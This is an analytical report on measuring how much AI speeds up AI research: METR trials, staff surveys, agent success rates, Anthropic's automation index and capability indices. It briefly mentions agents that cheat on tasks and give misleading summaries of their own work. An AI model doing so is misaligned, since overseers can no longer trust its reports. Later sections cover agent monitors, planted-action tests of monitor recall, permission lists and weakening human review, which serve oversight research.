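Speedup can be much larger than the increase in value. In an example adapted from METR, AI makes no difference to 36 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week. In the other four hours, she uses it to build a website for her results, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9. But without AI, she would never have spent three weeks on the website. If the website is worth as much to her team as four hours of her ordinary work, AI has not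 raised the value of her week. If it is worth three times as much, the value has risen by 20%.

In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) calls this kind of work a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because it takes little effort with AI. The note compares uplift in value with two measures of time. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would have taken without AI.

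Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making pull requests. Each document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, and the new day's work would take 24 hours without it. METR assumes for illustration that the value of a day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

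| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50x | 3.00x |

The gaps between the three measures grow as AI improves, so the choice of wording matters more each year. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics behind this ordering, which holds when people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. Under those conditions, a developer could ask about old tasks and new tasks separately and treat the answers as a lower and an upper bound on value. The order can reverse if people misjudge AI or use it for fun.

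Asking about broad categories of work, such as data analysis, does not solve the problem, because researchers may spend the same share of their time on data analysis as before but switch to analyses that AI does quickly. A fivefold speedup on those would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the analyses they used to do.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between people mattered little.

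Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Kwa reports that the developers nevertheless thought AI had sped them up by about 20%. If they meant that tasks took 20% less time, they estimated a speedup factor of 1.25 when the measured factor was 0.84, so their estimate was about 50% too high.

The slowdown result is out of date, because these developers used the tools of early 2025. Kwa also attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. The gap between their beliefs and the measured effect still matters, because METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people and the same quantity.

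METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Unlike the first trial, its raw results, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

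METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Recorded times were unreliable for developers who worked on something else while their agents ran. METR concludes that the true effect is probably larger than its estimate, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

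This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour with AI. By hand, eight would take 1.2 hours each and two would take 20 hours each. If she submits only the eight short ones, the trial measures a speedup of 1.2, but the speedup across all ten is about five. She might never have done the two long tasks by hand, though. In that case, five is an uplift on new tasks and overstates the gain in value. A trial that captured every task would therefore correct the estimate of time saved but would not measure how much more useful work she did.

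The design also slows participants down more as AI improves. If AI makes someone 1.2 times as fast, giving it up for a random half of her tasks adds 10% to her total time. If it makes her five times as fast, her total time triples. The trial is therefore hardest to staff when the effect is largest, and few managers at a frontier company would accept that delay to their research.

### Designs that could replace it

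METR is considering several alternatives, including better questionnaires and more tests of agents working alone. The table covers the ones that come closest to measuring people's productivity directly.

| Design | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial with higher pay | More people agree to work without AI | Leaves out long projects |
| Fixed tasks that the experimenters choose | Nobody can hold back tasks | Tasks may not resemble real research |
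| Random assignment of people instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks | More people refuse, and results are less precise |
| Analysis of agents' transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | Someone has to estimate the time by hand |

With a fixed set of tasks, skilled people need to do the tasks without AI only once, and the developer can then compare each new model with their results with little extra work. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, under set rules for when people can step in. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, people are adding little on those tasks. The comparison depends heavily on how skilled the people are, so a developer should report that too.

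METR (2026) tested a transcript-based method on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long the successful work would have taken an experienced engineer. METR then divided that estimate by the time each person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

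METR regards these as soft upper bounds on the true gain. People give agents tasks that suit them, and some of that work would not otherwise have happened. The model's time estimates were also usually longer than people's own. When METR asked several of the staff to estimate their own daily speedup, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. Few people spend all day with a coding agent, and someone who is four times as fast for half the day and unchanged for the other half is 2.5 times as fast overall.

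The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they could have missed gains from running agents in parallel. A new trial could randomise whole batches of tasks.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about speed and value. The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question.

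One question about value asked how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, which is close to serial labour acceleration. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. A third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months should put the fraction at one half, but answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because teams have to coordinate, but it was not clearly higher. Respondents were probably not distinguishing between the questions as finely as the wording required.

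Respondents also answered one of the value questions for other years. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3x figure fits what developers in its 2025 trial believed about their own speedup. Those developers were in fact slower with AI, so the agreement is a reason to doubt people's memories.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the trial made them more realistic, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. The highest answers look doubtful. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR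 emailed responded.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported getting 50% more done with AI, compared with 20% a year earlier. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has six answer bands for getting more done but only one for getting less done. The top band covers anything over 100%, so it doesn't distinguish a 2.1-fold increase from a tenfold one. Staff had to give their names, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have encouraged positive answers about its product.

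Respondents also estimated that Claude was involved in 59% of their work, and that 27% of that work would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying the two suggests that about 16% of all their work was extra. If the extra work was worthless, and shares of work correspond to shares of output, the 1.5-fold gain falls to about 1.26-fold. The extra work surely had some value, so this group's gain should lie between 1.26-fold and 1.5-fold, if they judged their output correctly.

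The fourfold gain that Greenblatt questioned was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition excludes whole projects that people took up because of AI, but not extra tasks within an existing project. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which would inflate their answers. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold, because many people may not have thought carefully about the definition.

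The reported gain rose from 1.5-fold to fourfold in seven months, but the two surveys don't show how much of the difference comes from the models. Some of the rise is probably real, since the models had improved a great deal. However, the first figure is an average and the second is a median, and the first survey covered engineers and researchers from across the company, while the second covered only research teams.

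### The survey in the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Its main evidence was another survey, this one of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey was too weak to support this claim.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, although those estimates imply very different levels of risk.

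METR also objected to the survey's framing. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have nudged staff towards understating the model's capabilities.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer above the lowest band. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, but following up only with those whose answers implied more risk can only move the result toward less risk.

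METR considered the small sample a minor issue. But even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no from the start, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use of the model.

### A procedure for surveying researchers

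A developer could avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Fix the questions. Ask about speed and value separately, in units of time, and say which AI tools respondents should imagine losing. Allow any number, including one below 1x. If a question has to change, give the old and new versions to random halves of the staff in the same round, so that readers can connect the two series.
2. Fix the panel. Choose researchers at random, including some who rarely use AI, and ask the same people every quarter. Add a few new people each time to replace those who leave. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of other people's work more soberly.
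3. Anchor the answers with examples. The researcher with the website should answer 3.9x for speed and about 1x for value. Include examples with both low and high answers, because a single number can pull responses towards it.
4. Publish the distribution, along with how many people were asked and how many answered. If nine people report 1.5x and one reports 20x, the median is 1.5x and the mean is 3.35x.
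5. Run a small trial once a year to calibrate the answers on speed.

For the trial, panel members could list 100 tasks that would each take no more than a few hours without AI, and forecast how long each would take that way. The developer would then allow AI on a random half. Participants should record any tasks they keep out of the trial, so that readers can judge how much this biases the result. If actual times typically differ from the forecasts by a factor of about 2.2, a measured speedup of two would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 2.7. That is too wide to detect a small change from one year to the next, but narrow enough to distinguish a twofold speedup from a fourfold one.

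Afterwards, participants estimate how much AI sped them up on those same tasks. If they estimate a threefold speedup and the trial measured a twofold one, they overestimate by a factor of 1.5. The developer can then publish the speedup from its survey both as reported and divided by 1.5. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated by about the same factor. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 would give about 2.7, though people with another year of practice may misjudge themselves less, or differently.

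This correction does not apply to the answers about value, because timing the work does not show whether it was worth doing. To check those answers, the developer could ask senior researchers to rate a random sample of finished work without telling them how much of it AI had done.

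## Measuring autonomy and human review

Surveys and trials measure how much more people get done with AI, but not how far AI agents would get on their own or how closely people check the agents' work. A developer has to measure both to know how much control it still has over its research.

### Scoring agents on real tasks

A developer can score its agents on the work its researchers actually give them:

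1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the agents' logs. One task may run over several sessions, so the developer needs a rule for where it starts and ends.
2. Estimate how long each task would take a skilled person without AI, and sort the tasks into bands, such as two to four hours.
3. Judge whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. Later evidence helps here, such as whether the researcher merged the code.
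4. Record each intervention, meaning a point where someone corrected the agent, gave it a missing idea or took over part of the work. Routine approvals should go in a separate column.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks. They complete 46 without help and another 30 after a researcher steps in, and they fail the other 24 without anyone stepping in. The unaided success rate is 46%, the overall success rate is 76% and the intervention rate is 30%. Among successful tasks, the intervention rate is 39%, so a developer should say which tasks its intervention rate covers.

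EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest results. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen describes the other 75% of the model-serving tasks as failures, but agents may have completed some of them after a hint.

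In March, 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded unaided. OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks of this length in the six months to July had an intervention. If that was also true in March, the total success rate that month was above 26%. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a low unaided success rate, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

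Agents appear to do much better on test tasks than on researchers' own requests. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR's time horizon is usually the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. The difference in tasks probably matters more than the difference between the two companies' models. Test tasks come with full instructions, while a researcher's request may depend on things that only colleagues know. Researchers may also step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished, which lowers the rate of unaided success.

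### Why the success rates are uncertain

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in its September analysis. A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and they affect the result as follows:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes

If the true success rate is 35%, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 20% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 44.5%. Failures are likely to be labelled as successes when the main evidence is the agent's own summary of what it did, particularly if the agent cheated on the task. Experts could grade a few hundred randomly chosen tasks to estimate both error rates, and the developer could then correct the measured rate.

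OpenAI also dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain and 32 of the other 70 as successes, the developer would report a 46% success rate. The true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, even if all 70 of those labels are correct. The uncertain tasks are also unlikely to be typical. It is easy to tell whether a bug fix worked, but a team may never find out whether an agent interpreted an odd result correctly.

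Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do, so success rates can change even when the agents don't. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because monitoring a run and writing code to serve models could both be three-hour tasks. At OpenAI's October rates, a group with equal numbers of the two would have a success rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to four fifths of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring did grow notably at OpenAI between January and August. The success rate can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder problems. Testing each new model on the same set of old tasks would show whether agents had improved, because the mix of work would stay constant.

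The time estimates are another source of error. METR (2026) had prepared its suite of 170 test tasks carefully, but it still revised the human time for 26 tasks when it updated the suite in January 2026. Tasks from a company's logs are harder to estimate, since usually nobody has done them by hand. If the estimates are too long, easy tasks end up in the hard bands and raise the success rates for those bands.

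The intervention rate also depends on how closely people are watching. The researcher with the data filter stepped in on three of twelve tasks. Suppose one of those interventions was to correct the unfair comparison. If she had missed it, her intervention rate would have fallen from 25% to 17%, and the agents would have looked more autonomous because she had accepted a wrong result.

### Anthropic's automation scale

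Success rates cover only the tasks that researchers delegate, whereas Anthropic's index of Claude-led work covers all of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, explains the index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. AI assists or collaborates at the lower levels, leads at level 4 while people only supervise, and does all the work at level 5.

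IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned levels of AI involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work and led or collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work had reached level 5.

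At least 64% of the work was therefore at the "collaborates" level. A modest improvement in the models could move much of it to level 4 within a few months, and the headline figure would jump. The rise from under 1% in February may also reflect many tasks reaching level 4 at about the same time. Publishing the share at every level each month would make such jumps easier to interpret.

The index also depends on how tasks are weighted. It weights them by how long people spend on them, so automating a task reduces its weight. Suppose two kinds of work each take ten hours a week, and then Claude takes the lead on one, leaving two hours of supervision. Claude leads half the work when measured by the old hours, but only a sixth when measured by the new ones. A developer can avoid this by fixing the weights at an early date and adding new kinds of work separately.

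Another weakness is that Claude rates its own contribution. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data to monitor these metrics. The evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often their ratings agree with Claude's.

### Cotra's removal test

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines full automation by whether the leading AI company could manage without its technical staff, which neither success rates nor Anthropic's index shows. AI research is fully automated if the company could fire all of them and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% arbitrary and adds three milestones that don't depend on it. The table assumes that AI has doubled the company's pace, so people without AI would progress half as fast as they do with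 it.

| Milestone | Definition | Pace of AI alone, if people and AI together make 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can make some progress without people | Above 0 |
| Parity | Removing AI would slow progress more than removing people | Above 50 |
| Full automation | Removing technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | Above 75 |
| Supremacy | Removing people would speed progress up | Above 100 |

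The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, since tractors and harvesters don't run farms by themselves. AI could likewise make research many times faster without being able to do any of it alone.

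In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected agents working without people to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity could follow about two years later.

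High success rates on single tasks would not show that agents can complete a whole project. If agents succeed at each step of a 20-step project 95% of the time, they will complete all 20 only 36% of the time, unless they can find and fix their own mistakes. Cotra also expects adequacy to be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

A developer could run a smaller version of the test by giving agents a whole research project and a compute budget, allowing no human contact for a month, and comparing the result with that of an ordinary team on a similar project. The agents would still benefit from people having chosen the project and built the infrastructure beforehand, an advantage that the full test would eventually remove.

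### What a review ratio leaves out

A review ratio is the share of AI-produced work that a human checked before anyone used it. "Checked" can mean reading every line and rerunning the experiment, or glancing at a summary and clicking a button. A developer can define the ratio more precisely or add other measures.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes reviewed | How much of the work gets any human check | A glance counts as much as an audit |
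| Share of lines reviewed | More weight for large changes that skip review | Same problem |
| Depth of review | What the reviewer read, ran or recalculated | Reviewers have to record it honestly |
| Review time per change or per line | Whether attention keeps up with output | Long reviews can be careless too |
| Defects found later | Whether review is working | Results arrive late, and some defects never surface |

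Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week, each 100 lines long, and people spend 100 hours reviewing them. That is an hour per change, or 36 seconds per line. With agents, the team merges 250 changes a week, each 200 lines long. People still review every change, but they still have only 100 hours to do it. The review ratio stays at 100%, while review time falls to 24 minutes per change, or 7.2 seconds per line. Because the changes are longer, time per line falls by 80%, compared with 60% for time per change.

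If there is one defect in every 1,000 lines, the team used to produce ten defects a week and now produces 50. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of them before and catch 30% now that they are reading faster. The number of defects that get past review would rise from three a week to 35. The drop in the catch rate is hypothetical, and automated tests might catch many of these defects, but the review ratio would be 100% either way.

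Chan and colleagues propose checking how well review works by looking back at a random sample of AI-produced work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped the reviewer, what defects emerged, how serious they were and when someone found them. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the work needs more oversight.

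A developer comparing defect rates over time should count only defects found within a fixed period after each change, such as 90 days, because people have had less time to find defects in last month's code than in last year's. Reviewed code may also have more known defects than unreviewed code, because people send their riskiest changes for review and reviewers find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. A developer could measure the effect of more thorough review by randomly assigning some low-risk changes to light or thorough review and then auditing both groups equally. Defects in research are harder to define than bugs in code, since experts can disagree about whether an analysis is wrong.

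Time records would show whether people have enough time for review. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, separating ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from directing agents, debugging their behaviour and reviewing their output. A large shift towards working with agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from a screen, such as thinking about a problem on a walk, and staff may object to the surveillance.

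Employees at Anthropic are already short of time to review their agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. Much of the text may not need careful reading, but someone still has to decide which parts do.

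### Monitors, permissions and important decisions

Developers also use AI to monitor their agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Around 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to people.

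A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor misses most of them. To tell the difference, a developer has to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor catches. This monitoring also cannot replace the review of research results. An agent's unfair comparison of two models, for example, is not a dangerous action, so a safety monitor would not be expected to block it.

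A permission list describes what agents may do without human review. Chan and colleagues recommend recording the level of human approval required for each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or accessing sensitive data. For example, agents might be free to start experiments below 100 chip-hours, but need one person's approval up to 10,000 and a committee's approval beyond that. If the company raises the first limit to 1,000 chip-hours, its agents have more autonomy even if their success rate stays the same.

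Practice can differ from the written rules, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. A developer should also publish how many requests reviewers refused and how long decisions took. If reviewers approved 99.9% of requests in a median of four seconds, the approval step probably provides little control. A high approval rate alone is less worrying, since the agents may be making sensible requests.

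*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as where to take the research. But an agent can lead a trivial task, or influence a major decision while only assisting, so measuring its influence requires looking at the decisions themselves.

Chan and colleagues propose a short survey whenever a developer launches a large training run, divides compute among teams or deploys a model. The people responsible would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or flagged a risk that changed the outcome. They would also report whether they adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes, and how they checked it. At OpenAI, where people still make the major decisions, the survey could show how often they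 just accept an agent's recommendation. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so the developer should compare some answers with the agents' logs.

### Why more autonomy can mean less assurance

Review takes up more of the total time as everything else gets faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company regards as an example of Amdahl's law. According to this law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing a change used to take 70% of the time and reviewing it 30%, then:

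speedup = 1 / (0.7 / writing speedup + 0.3 / review speedup)

If agents write code ten times as fast and review takes as long as before, the team finishes each change 2.7 times as fast. If reviewers also spend 80% less time, it finishes each change 7.7 times as fast. A team under pressure can therefore gain far more speed by skimming the code than by getting a faster agent. Some of that gain may be temporary, because one missed bug can ruin a training run that took weeks.

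Autonomy can also make the remaining review less effective. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor agents continuously in ways that employees would not accept. More autonomy need not reduce assurance if the company uses some of the time it saves to review those records.

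Neither autonomy nor review ratios can be converted directly into a speedup. An agent might spend two days alone on a task that it could have finished in an hour with one hint, so insisting on autonomy would slow the research. A falling review ratio could mean that people are saving time, or that agents are producing a lot of code that nobody needs. A large speedup is also possible with little autonomy. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic's faster progress comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

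## Checking claims against the rate at which models improve

A real speedup in research should eventually make models improve faster. Suppose the researcher's team adopts 14 improvements a year like her data filter, each cutting the training compute needed for a given score by 5%. Together they reduce the compute to about half. If AI doubles the number of improvements to 28, the compute falls to about a quarter. A developer can check a claimed speedup against how fast its models improve, and verbose code or idle agents can't inflate the result. The check does not show what caused a change, and it can miss a speedup if new ideas become harder to find at the same time.

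### Compute efficiency

The fifth metric that Chan and colleagues propose is the yearly gain in compute efficiency, expressed as a percentage reduction in compute. If this year's methods reach a benchmark score with half the compute that last year's needed, efficiency has doubled. The percentage is hard to interpret when progress is fast. For example, a fourfold gain is a 75% reduction. If the pace then doubled, the yearly gain would be 16-fold, but the reduction would rise only to 94%.

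A developer can estimate the gain by training several models with each year's methods, using different amounts of compute, and comparing their scores. The scores in this table are invented.

| Training compute | Last year's methods | This year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30% | 33% |
| 10 units | 40% | 43% |
| 100 units | 50% | 53% |

Last year's methods need 100 units of compute to score 50%. This year's methods score ten points higher with each tenfold increase in compute, so they would reach 50% at about 50 units, a twofold gain. The drawback is that the developer may have to train models it will never use. Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by measuring only post-training or by making a rougher estimate from existing runs. They also recommend measuring inference compute. A model that reasons for longer can reach the same score with less training, so measuring only training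 compute could overstate the gain.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months means yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Anthropic's old estimate was that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. If algorithms accounted for two thirds of that growth, as Greenblatt assumes, they contributed about 11-fold a year. The two estimates cover different periods, and Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. But the gap between the estimates is larger than the effect of doubling the pace of progress, so a developer should compare its progress only with its own earlier results from the same method.

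Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Between those sizes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. A company that buys more chips can therefore raise its compute efficiency without any new ideas. It may also underrate a good idea tested only on small models.

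Even an accurate figure for compute efficiency does not show how good the best model is. The compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best score stayed at 75%.

### How a capability index works

A capability index tracks the best models directly. The most widely used is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Averaging benchmark scores would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a single question:

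chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 0.1, the chance rises to 73% for a model 10 points above the difficulty, 88% at 20 points and 98% at 40 points. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. The fitted abilities make it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models took some of each one's tests.

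Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point on the scale is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. The two values are arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not "7% better" than one at 150. Comparing rates of progress also assumes that a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130, which nobody can verify directly.

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of the internal benchmarks include results for other companies' models, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. To estimate the uncertainty in the index, Anthropic recalculates it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

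### The jump in April 2026

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots against time the models that advanced its own frontier. It fits one straight line before a chosen break date and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of two means the models gained points twice as fast after the break as before it.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a trend of 13.6 points a year for the eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line:

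5.8 / 13.6 × 12 months = 5.1 months

It was therefore about five months ahead of the trend line, though this figure is rough. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Applying the same margins here gives a lead of about three to nine months, before allowing for uncertainty in the line.

The slope ratio is even less certain. Anthropic tried three break dates, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28.

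| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28x |

With the later break, the new slope depends mainly on two models that came out two months apart. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, the error would add about 12 points a year to the slope, nearly as much as the old trend's slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The 1.86 figure is more reliable because it covers a longer period, but it still depends heavily on one model.

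Someone who picks the break date after noticing a jump will also tend to find a large ratio. Anthropic tried to guard against this by recalculating the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model would have looked like a break. A developer could go further and fix the break date before it scores the next model.

### Opus 4.7 and the models that followed

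Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. Its score didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that advance its frontier. But if better research methods had caused Mythos Preview's jump, they should probably have helped Opus 4.7 too. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes Opus 4.7's score as evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger, and adds that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it.

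In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also considers an unusually large training run among the most likely explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep making jumps of that size, so a larger run would make progress arrive sooner without starting a faster trend. But METR was later confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it found by October.

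Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry. Of the 13 models that set records on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, only the last, Claude Fable 5, came from Anthropic. Todd cites an outside estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, when the industry-wide trend was at about 159.5. That would put the model only about one month ahead of the industry's trend, though it was five months ahead of Anthropic's own. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it is not independent evidence. Todd had also heard that it was slightly too high.

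He had also heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An error like this can change how many points are gained each year, but it multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview and almost exactly two months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that didn't change the rate of progress, and that the new score was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. That conclusion was too strong, because a doubled pace would have added only about 2.3 more points in those two months, and each score had a margin of error of about ±4 points.

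In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and became the first Opus model above the old line. This result was harder to explain as a single jump in size. If Mythos Preview had been above the line only because it was larger, a later Opus model should have stayed on the line, unless Anthropic had made that one larger too. Anthropic did not interpret the score as a further change of slope, but acknowledged that the picture was "not conclusive".

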